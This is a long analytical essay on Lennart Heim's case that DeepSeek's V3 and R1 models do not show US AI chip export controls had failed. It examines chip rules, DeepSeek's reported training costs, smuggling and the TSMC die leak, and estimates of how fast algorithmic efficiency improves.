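# Lennart Heim on whether DeepSeek shows that US chip export controls have failed

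## The chip controls, DeepSeek's models and the claim of failure

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two artificial intelligence models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones at a low reported training cost. Many commentators concluded that US controls on AI chip exports to China had failed. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the computing power used for AI, argued that this did not follow.

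Heim came to policy from electrical engineering. According to his author page at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, he led the research on computing power in a technology and security centre at RAND, an American policy research organisation, when DeepSeek's models appeared. He had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose staff page still listed him as an adjunct fellow as of March 2026, with RAND as his main post.

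### Compute, training and deployment

Compute is the computing power companies use to develop and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones.

Training is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process trillions of fragments of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Developers also run many smaller experiments before the final run.

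Deployment, or inference, means running the finished model, either to answer users or to generate data for further training. Memory is often the bottleneck because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters and the record of the conversation while generating an answer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips, is therefore especially important for deployment.

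A reasoning model works through long intermediate steps before it answers, so each answer takes more computing time. Heim gave an example in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast conversation with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. A model that used to reply in one second might now take ten, and nobody else can use those chips during that time.

### The rules up to January 2025

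Since 7 October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and the machines and parts used to make them. The original rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its total processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so a chip that stayed under either limit was legal to sell.

Gregory Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the House science committee on 8 April 2025, draws partly on conversations with officials. According to Allen, officials knew that the rule would stop Nvidia from shipping its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need the usual several years to design a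 chip that the rule allowed.

Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links to other chips but left their processing power unchanged. It did not need a new design because the redundancy it builds into its chips to work around manufacturing defects also let it modify them after production. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100.

Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. Ashley Lin and Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), date this earlier, to a month after the rule. The government did not correct it until 17 October 2023, the date that Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives for the second set of controls. Chinese firms could therefore buy A800s and H800s legally for a year. Allen had no unit numbers, but Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly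 that year exceeded $9 billion.

The 2023 rule blocked both chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Sources disagree on how much weaker it is than the H100. Lin and Heim give the H100 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure they take from a hardware news site. The larger gap fits better with the H20 being legal under the 2023 rule, which blocked even the A800, a chip a generation older than the H100. The H20 does have more memory, with 96 gigabytes against 80 in the common version of the H100.

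| Nvidia chip | Design | Under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Full versions | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800, H800 | Same processing power, slower links | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | Much less processing power, large fast memory | Not yet on the market | Free to export |

In December 2024 the government restricted HBM as well. Press reports of the plan had appeared in July, and Lin and Heim think the delay let China stockpile enough memory to supply its own chipmakers for a while. The H20, which comes with HBM already installed, could still be exported legally.

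The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025, in its last days. One, the AI diffusion framework, set conditions on chip exports to most of the world, partly to deal with smuggling and with Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad. The other tightened the checks that contract chipmakers must make on their customers, after reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies, the bare circuits inside the chips, for the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek had already released V3, so neither rule could have affected it. The US government has changed the controls again since.

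### What DeepSeek reported for V3

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Kevin Xu, a technology investor whom Jordan Schneider interviewed for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, noted that the company had probably run its own data centre since 2019 and was under little pressure to make money from its models. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or a fragment of one). This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves a great deal of computation by sending each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaving the rest idle. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates the model's performance as on a par with two leading American models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reports that V3 trailed both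 on a test of factual knowledge in English, and trailed Claude slightly on engineering tasks.

The engineers measured the cost in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, the main stage, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours on H800s. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took 119,000 hours, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. That makes 2.788 million hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour,

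$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000.$$

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the whole computation comes to

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{2{,}048} \approx 1{,}361 \text{ hours} \approx 57 \text{ days}.$$

The number of hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported figure. The number is also low compared with similar models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the 30.84 million hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, on the better H100 chip. Most of this elevenfold difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion, also about eleven times as many.

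The dollar figure covers less than many headlines implied. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the same report that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Allen put the number of those experiments in the hundreds. In *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Sihao Huang added staff time, data acquisition and infrastructure to the list of omissions. (Allen also told the committee that the figure excludes post-training, which is not quite right, because DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours for it.) During post-training, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by having it learn from a model of the R1 series, and the total also appears to exclude the cost of building that model.

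The $5.6 million is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips either. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, whose estimate Allen repeated, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s), plus 10,000 A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If that is right, V3 was trained on about 4% of the newer chips. But SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and other accounts differ. Heim and Huang, for instance, wrote of a reported 50,000 H800s. The claim about H100s is the most sensitive, because it has never been legal to sell that chip to China and DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any it owned. Allen accepted that H800s would have been enough to train V3, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's engineering choices make most sense on chips with slow links between them.

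So the figure fairly measures the cost of the final training run, but it is a poor measure of what a company needs before it can do one. American firms do not publish their costs on the same basis, and the hundreds of millions of dollars their executives mention probably cover much more than a final run.

### R1 and the reaction

R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek built this reasoning model on V3's base by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing,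 and ran a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

The standard for such models was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called R1 the first to match o1's performance publicly, before any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and charged about 4% of o1's price for using it. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to Allen's earlier CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That day, the NASDAQ index fell by more than 3%.

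Allen was less impressed by DeepSeek than Ball was. He judged its January models comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer, which would put DeepSeek about half a year behind. He thought the press coverage was out of proportion and attributed it partly to R1 displaying its chain of reasoning, which users of free chatbots had not seen before and clearly enjoyed.

### The case against the controls

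The simplest charge was that the controls had not stopped a Chinese company from building a model near the frontier. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says R1 appeared "contrary to what export controls promised". American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership Moving Beyond Restrictions* concludes that American efforts, including the chip controls, "have fallen short of their objectives". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that R1 "shines a spotlight on the limits of the US export control system", because technology had moved in a way regulators did not foresee.

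The fact behind this charge is well established, and Allen, who wants stricter enforcement, granted the charge "some merit". How damaging it is depends on the purpose of the controls. If they were meant to keep China from training any model of this class, V3 shows that they failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes the more careful claim that controls "cannot completely prevent" a country from developing near-frontier models, which is compatible with their having slowed China down. The American Action Forum's reasoning also has a weakness, because it rests on DeepSeek having used chips that the rules did not cover, and that could equally support wider rules.

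A more ambitious claim was that efficiency can substitute for chips. If good software lets a developer get the same result with weaker or fewer chips, then limiting chips achieves little, even if the limit is well enforced. Gupta and colleagues had made this case in November 2024, before V3 came out. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent had just released and said it had trained on H20s. They credited several techniques. The model is a mixture of experts, like V3. Tencent did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to two and a half times as fast, and it used free software from Microsoft to split the model across many chips so that no single chip had to hold all of it. In their view, such gains "have eroded the moat" created by the controls, and any regulatory threshold based on hardware performance will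 become outdated as software improves.

The argument is good, but the example supports it only weakly. Gupta and colleagues read Tencent's published code to check which chips it had used, but the code could establish only that they were recent Nvidia data-centre chips, and the claim that they were H20s relies on Tencent's own statement. Hunyuan-Large matched other freely downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's own V2, so the result did not show that H20s could produce a model as good as the best closed American ones. The same paper also documents Tencent's use of restricted A100s on another project, and the smuggling, stockpiling and foreign rentals through which Chinese firms obtained better chips. Those firms evidently do not regard software as a full substitute for better chips.

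V3 and R1 gave the argument a much stronger example. A week after R1's release, Rinehart (2025) wrote in *AI's Emerging Paradox* that the model challenged the assumption that progress at the cutting edge "requires massive computational resources". Many investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Allen rejected this part of the critics' case outright. The two sides disagree most about whether cheaper training makes chips less important.

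The boldest claim was that the controls had backfired. John Villasenor made the fullest case for it in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025), arguing that "Scarcity fosters innovation." In his view, American companies with almost unlimited compute feel little pressure to use it well, while engineers in China know they cannot get to the top by adding more chips, so they look for better methods. The controls "may actually be accelerating" the progress they were meant to impede. He also argued that China will inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips, and will then have both the chips and the efficient algorithms.

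Others agreed with at least the first step. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that American policy had "created a need" for a more efficient approach. Carter Price and Brien Alkire, Heim's colleagues at RAND, also said that the limits on chips had pushed firms like DeepSeek to optimise. V3's design supports this. The 2022 rule had left DeepSeek with chips with slow links, and its engineers worked extensively on that problem. They wrote their own communication software and scheduled the computation so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

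The controls are not the only explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency. Allen traced DeepSeek's habits to High-Flyer, since trading firms have always worked to make their own machines run faster. Villasenor also made his argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. To show that the controls backfired, a critic has to show that Chinese AI is further ahead than it would have been with free access to Nvidia's best chips, and clever engineering alone does not establish that.

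The prediction about Chinese chips is harder to assess from early 2025, and Villasenor gave no evidence for the word "inevitably". China was already trying to make advanced chips before the controls. According to Allen, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had been producing chips on its 7-nanometre line, the most advanced in the country, since July 2021, more than a year before the first rule. The controls may have given Chinese buyers a stronger reason to use domestic chips, but they also cut SMIC off from some of the tools it needed to make more.

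### When Heim replied

Heim first addressed the question in a conversation with Miller, *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age with Chris Miller + Lennart Heim* (2024). ChinaTalk released the audio on 23 December 2024, three days before V3 came out and four weeks before R1. Heim said that "it's wrong to conclude that export controls aren't working" just because DeepSeek had a model as good as OpenAI's or nearly so. He did not name the model, but he most likely meant a preview version of R1, whose test results had been public since November. He cannot have been responding to the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek had not yet published.

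Heim responded to the wider alarm in three essays over nine days. He wrote the first with Sihao Huang in the week after R1's release, and RAND dated its version 28 January 2025. He and Konstantin Pilz published *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* in Just Security on 3 February. His essay with Lin appeared in The Wire China on 5 February, and RAND also published it.

Heim disputed that one company's success showed the export controls had failed. He argued that controls take years to have an effect and that they affect a country's total supply of chips more than any single training run. He did not question DeepSeek's ability. He and Huang called its achievements "genuine and significant" and regarded the reported cost of V3 as roughly in line with the long decline in training costs.

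## Heim's case that the controls act slowly and on China's whole stock of chips

### Why early 2025 was too soon to judge

Export controls on chips affect future deliveries but not the chips a company already owns, which keep working for years. Heim based his first reply to the claim of failure on this. He and Huang wrote that hardware controls "haven't yet had time to bite", arguing that real restrictions began only in October 2023, when the US government stopped sales of the H800. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s.

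Chinese firms were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American firms were building centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the "real test" to come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading or expansion. Much would then depend on how large training runs became. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Heim said that current models used around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could probably still get, and that future ones might need millions. He and Huang wrote in their essay that if the next generation needed 100,000 chips, the controls would significantly affect China's best models. Allen, in his CSIS report, also wrote that the greatest effects were "well ahead in the future".

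Heim's argument also depends on Chinese chips staying behind, because China can replace old chips with its own. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China has never been able to import. Heim said that a country without them often ends up with chips four to six times slower than the best. In their RAND essay, Lin and Heim pointed to Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The Ascend 910B of 2022 had only 1.2 times the performance of the first Ascend 910, while the industry's leaders were tripling theirs with each generation.

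How well the timing argument fits DeepSeek depends on which chips the company had and when it got them, and Heim's figures vary. On the podcast he mentioned a reported 20,000 A100s from before the controls. The figure in both later essays is 10,000, which is also how many the hedge fund High-Flyer bought in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). That SemiAnalysis article is the source of the most widely repeated estimate of DeepSeek's holdings. The 50,000 H800s that Heim and Huang mentioned are probably a garbled version of the SemiAnalysis estimate, which covers three kinds of chip and includes only about 10,000 H800s. The chips were in several places, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer.

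The difference is large. If one H100 does the work of 6.7 H20s, as Lin and Heim have it, SemiAnalysis's mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s has the processing power of

$$10{,}000 + 10{,}000 + \frac{30{,}000}{6.7} \approx 24{,}500 \text{ H100s},$$

about half of what 50,000 H800s would provide. It also fits the timing argument less well. DeepSeek could have bought the H800s before October 2023, but the H20s came later, and so, probably, did any smuggled H100s. On these numbers, more than half of DeepSeek's newer computing power probably arrived after the date on which Heim thought real controls began.

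V3 is a better case for Heim. Its training run needed only 2,048 H800s, and the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. The researchers could not confirm which chips DeepSeek had used, but they calculated that its methods would achieve the reported efficiency on H800s.

### One training run and a country's chips

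Heim did not expect even well-established controls to reliably prevent a model like V3. He and Huang argued that controls are less able to affect a single training run than a whole ecosystem, because one run needs so few of a country's chips. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, China had imported H20s with the combined power of about 220,000 H100s by April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20. V3's cluster had less than 1% of that power, even without counting the other chips in the country.

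Heim makes this argument most fully in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), an essay that ChinaTalk first published on 29 April 2025. He compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each and has little room to try new products. A rival with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more sales. Similarly, Heim argued, a country short of chips can build a competitive model, but it can support fewer leading AI companies, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users.

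On the podcast, Heim described how such a shortage could lead to further shortages. A company that can serve only 1 million users when it could have had 10 million collects less training data and earns less, so it can buy fewer chips for the next round, and its next model is worse as well. Heim acknowledged that the Chinese state could weaken this effect by paying for chips that do not yet bring in revenue.

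Miller raised a harder problem in the same conversation. AI chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the United States in 2024, which is odd if China was short of them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had also not increased their investment the way American companies had. Miller suggested reasons unrelated to export controls, including doubts about demand, fear that a chatbot would say something politically sensitive, and caution after Beijing's crackdown on technology firms in 2019 and 2020. If those were the main obstacles, Chinese companies would have served fewer users and bought fewer chips even without the controls.

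Heim and Huang had warned that DeepSeek would struggle with a surge of users, and events soon gave them some support. After R1's release, the service suffered widespread outages, and the company stopped accepting new accounts for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. China may still have had spare chips in 2024, when few people wanted to use Chinese models, even if DeepSeek had too few in January 2025.

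Heim and Huang also wrote that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on deployment. The Information reported that ChatGPT was using about 290,000 of the 350,000 A100-equivalent chips in a cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, or more than 80% (quoted in Willison 2024). But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on deployment in 2024 and $5 billion on research and training, which puts deployment at only 26%. This estimate leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and the underlying documents relied on projections for the last quarter. It does cover all of OpenAI's own computing, though, while the earlier figure covers only one cluster. The claim that 60–80% is typical therefore looks doubtful for a leading developer.

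The supply argument can still hold after this correction, because the final training run uses a small share of compute either way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They found 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at another, MiniMax, over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A chip shortage might therefore hurt researchers before users.

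But the same study points to a weakness in Heim's argument. A company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments, so it may reach the same result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. To the extent that the explanation is true, restricting China's experiments does less damage while Chinese firms are following than it would if they were trying to lead.

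### Ten times as many "AI workers"

In the April essay, Heim gave an economic reason for caring about total compute. He asked readers to think of AI systems as remote colleagues who do intellectual work. The number of these workers a country can employ depends on its chips, so the United States, with "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China", could employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. The extra research and higher productivity would then add to the American lead.

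The tenfold figure is on the high side. The chart in the RAND version shows the United States with 77% of total compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Epoch AI's later numbers imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the American share was still 77%, the ratio would be between eight and nine to one. The American lead in compute is very large on any of these estimates. Inferring a lead in work done from it also requires assuming that models are equally efficient on both sides and that American firms have useful work for all of those chips.

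Heim and Huang also cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging a "4x compute disadvantage". This misreads him. In ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview, the interviewer asks where the gap between Chinese and foreign models comes from. Liang answers that the best Chinese developers might need twice the computing power because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learn less from the same data:

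$$2 \times 2 = 4.$$

So he was estimating how much more compute Chinese developers needed to get the same result, not comparing how many chips each side had. Allen's report describes a similar remark as an estimate of the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, which does not fit this interview either. Read this way, the remark is awkward for the critics too, since it suggests that almost two years of controls had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones.

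Liang's comment about the chip embargo supports Heim. Later in the interview, asked about financing, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He apparently still held this view in 2026. According to minutes of an investor meeting reported in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed all the differences with the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. He also reportedly said that China invests less capital in AI, which is closer to Miller's explanation than to Heim's. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes.

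### What Heim conceded

Heim opens his April essay by predicting that China would probably match the capabilities of American models that year. He thought this would alarm people in Washington and wanted to prepare them for it. He called the narrow gap between the two countries' models "neither permanent nor strategically decisive", so he seems to have expected the United States to pull ahead again.

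Heim also criticized enforcement, writing that the government's response was "too little, too late" in every case. He cited the H800, the stockpiling of memory, the continued sale of H20s, and Chinese companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Some of those companies had built physical bridges to unlisted facilities to use the advanced chipmaking equipment there.

By far the biggest failure involved TSMC. The rules barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei, which was on the Entity List, and from making powerful AI chips for any Chinese customer. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had probably manufactured the die inside it. Heim said on the podcast that TSMC should have noticed, because the die measured about 600 square millimetres, far more than a phone chip, and a manufacturer works closely with the designer of a chip like that. He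 suspected that TSMC's lawyers did not talk to its engineers.

Lin and Heim wrote in February 2025 that the breach involved at least hundreds of thousands of dies. By April, Heim's estimate was nearly 3 million, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Government officials gave Allen a lower figure of more than 2 million. The dies matched a design that the Chinese company Sophgo had ordered, and they most likely ended up with Huawei. TSMC faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales.

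Heim valued the dies at about 1 million H100s, which is probably too high. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and Allen reported that DeepSeek's tests put it at roughly 60% of an H100's performance in deployment. Industry sources also told him that about a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, when the manufacturer joins the dies to their memory. If all 3 million dies went into 910Cs, that would give

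$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 0.75 \times 0.6 = 675{,}000 \text{ H100s},$$

and Allen's 2 million dies would give 450,000. Even the lower number is about eighteen times the computing power of DeepSeek's newer chips on SemiAnalysis's estimate.

This leak matters more for Heim's case than V3 or R1 does. If the purpose of the controls is to limit China's total supply, a leak of this size is much better evidence of whether they are working than one good model is. Heim thought the leak was much larger than smuggling, and said even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. Those estimates now look much too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 169,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. Its central estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000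 to 1.6 million. If Huawei had turned all of its TSMC dies into working chips by then, those chips and the smuggled ones could together account for more than half of the country's AI computing power.

### What would count against the argument

Heim argued that it was too early to judge the controls but did not say when it would be possible, and an argument like that can protect a policy from criticism indefinitely. But he named conditions for it, and some of them could prove false. His timing argument is wrong if Chinese companies replace and enlarge their data centres about as easily as American companies do. It would also be wrong if leading models come to need well over 100,000 chips and Chinese developers keep up without clusters that large. He said on the podcast that the controls would become ineffective if compute stopped being the main determinant of what AI can do, though he thought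 a great deal would have to change first.

At least one prominent comparison of data centres so far supports Heim's case. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

One can also set a reasonable deadline for the controls to show results. If real controls began in October 2023, and a missing chip takes a year or two to affect the models a company releases, some effect on Chinese models should have been visible by the end of 2025. But each new leak gives defenders a reason to postpone the deadline. Lin and Heim wrote that DeepSeek's success exposed gaps in the early rules but "does not show that they can't work". That is true, but it is a claim about what better controls could do, and the critics were judging the controls that existed. Heim himself describes "a pattern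 of failures", which makes it harder to treat the failures as accidents that don't reflect on the policy.

If early 2025 was too soon to call the controls a failure, it was also too soon to call them a success. Heim was not always consistent about this. In the same essay that says the controls had not had time to take effect, he and Huang write that they "already impact Chinese AI development", and by April he wrote that they had "substantially slowed" China's progress in AI and semiconductors. These claims are consistent with the timing argument if the early effects came mainly from restrictions on chipmaking machines, which Heim said began in 2018 for EUV machines. The Ascend 910B's small improvement is some evidence for that. He offered much less evidence that controls on the chips themselves had already slowed Chinese AI.

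Allen's report makes the comparison needed, between China with the controls and China without them. Before the controls took effect, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones, and Allen thought it entirely possible that without them China would have been ahead by 2025. But Miller's doubts apply here too, because Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies, like the controls, came before the two countries' spending diverged.

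### What officials said the controls were for

Heim's critics could fairly ask whether he had changed the goal, since they had judged the controls by the quality of China's best models and he was measuring total compute. He had made the same argument on the podcast before V3's release, so he did not adopt this standard in response to the model. That does not show whether the government used the same standard.

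The official purpose of the controls in 2022 was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule (2022) refers to China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Heim noted that frontier AI hardly came up in discussions of the controls that year and became a theme only in 2023. Three weeks after the rule's release, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, explained it at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said, "Our actions are purely about national security," and denied any aim of destroying China's economy. When a researcher asked whether the economic damage might exceed the military effect, he replied that the rule covered only the most advanced chips, which China could use for better sensors, radar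 and precision weapons, and for AI that represses its own people.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a broader aim that September. In a passage reproduced by ChinaTalk, he says that staying a couple of generations ahead is no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This is fairly close to Heim's position, because Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips and did not promise that China would be unable to build a good model. Analysts disagreed about how quickly the policy should work. An early CSIS assessment said the measures were meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says their designers wanted to degrade China's AI capabilities over time.

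So Heim's standard has some support in what officials said, and it is a reply to people who thought the controls were supposed to make a model like V3 impossible. In his April argument about AI workers, Heim goes further and counts a wider American economic lead as a success for the controls, although Estevez had denied that they had an economic purpose. Heim would presumably answer that economic strength supports national power, as the essay says.

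Of the controls' aims, the military one is the hardest to judge from China's total supply of chips. Heim and Huang acknowledged in a note to their essay that a shortage of compute could seriously hinder uses that need AI on a large scale, such as mass surveillance, but would matter less for applications with a single user. A government can also decide who gets scarce chips first. A Chinese weapons programme that needed one good model and a few thousand chips to run it would probably be among the last users in the country to face a shortage.

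## Whether cheaper training makes chips matter less

Heim's argument about total supply assumes that compute stays valuable. The critics' second claim was that good software can make up for missing chips, and V3's low cost seemed to prove it. Heim agreed that software was making AI cheaper, but he did not think V3 was unusual in this respect or that cheaper training makes chips less important.

### How unusual V3's cost was

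In their RAND essay, Lin and Heim wrote that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months for 12 years. That makes 18 halvings:

$$\frac{12 \times 12}{8} = 18, \qquad 2^{18} \approx 262{,}000.$$

Cheaper hardware comes on top of this, since the performance a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

The eight-month figure most likely comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which puts the halving time at 8.4 months. The estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Over 12 years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a total gain of about 145,000-fold, but 14.3 months gives about 1,000-fold and 4.5 months gives more than 4 billion-fold. The figure of 262,000 is therefore unreliable as a measurement. Judging V3 requires only about the last two years of the trend, over which the same interval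 implies a gain of between 3 and 40 times.

Writing in Just Security, Heim and Pilz estimated that a final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should cost around $3 million by early 2025. They did not set out the calculation, but it is possible to get close to their answer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, repeat a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 22 months before R1. Applying both trends over that time gives

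$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{2^{22/8} \times 2^{22/24}} \approx \$8\text{ million}.$$

Developers finish training well before release, so starting eight months earlier lowers the estimate to about $3 million. V3's reported $5.6 million falls between the two estimates, and V3 is a better model than GPT-4. So V3 was roughly on trend and perhaps a little ahead of it, though the $100 million may cover more than a final training run.

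Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be behind the best American models by roughly another factor of two. On those estimates, it would be normal for a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30–50 million, V3 was five to nine times cheaper. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor and would not give an exact cost, but his figures are at least consistent with Heim's.

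DeepSeek trained V3 with one-eleventh of the chip hours Meta used for Llama 3.1, which is harder to reconcile with the trend because Llama 3.1 had come out only months earlier. But the mixture-of-experts design behind most of the gap was already public. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a roughly sevenfold training speed-up from a version of this design that Google researchers had published by 2022.

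### Newer estimates of the trend

A halving time of 8.4 months means that efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year. Most newer estimates are as fast or faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks. They measured how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but the range is wide, from 1 to 50, because only three model families, all Meta's, had enough data.

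*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses the falling price of running freely downloadable models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, this gives a gain of 3.2 times a year, close to the figure for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2–6 times, but this appears to be the 2024 study's interval expressed as a yearly rate, so it adds no independent support. If the true rate is towards the higher end, V3 was even less remarkable than Heim thought.

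Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether there is a steady trend. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and found that together these had raised training efficiency less than tenfold. They estimate that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from learning to balance a model's size against the amount of training data.

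Both changes help more at larger scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older network at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the result to a model like V3 is a very long extrapolation. If the result holds at that scale, though, the eight-month figure describes developers whose computing budgets were growing quickly, and a developer with a small, fixed budget gained much less.

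### Who benefits from an efficiency gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown had worked out what cheaper training means for competition more than a year before V3. They treat a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ that a developer spends on training compute:

$$p = f_t(i).$$

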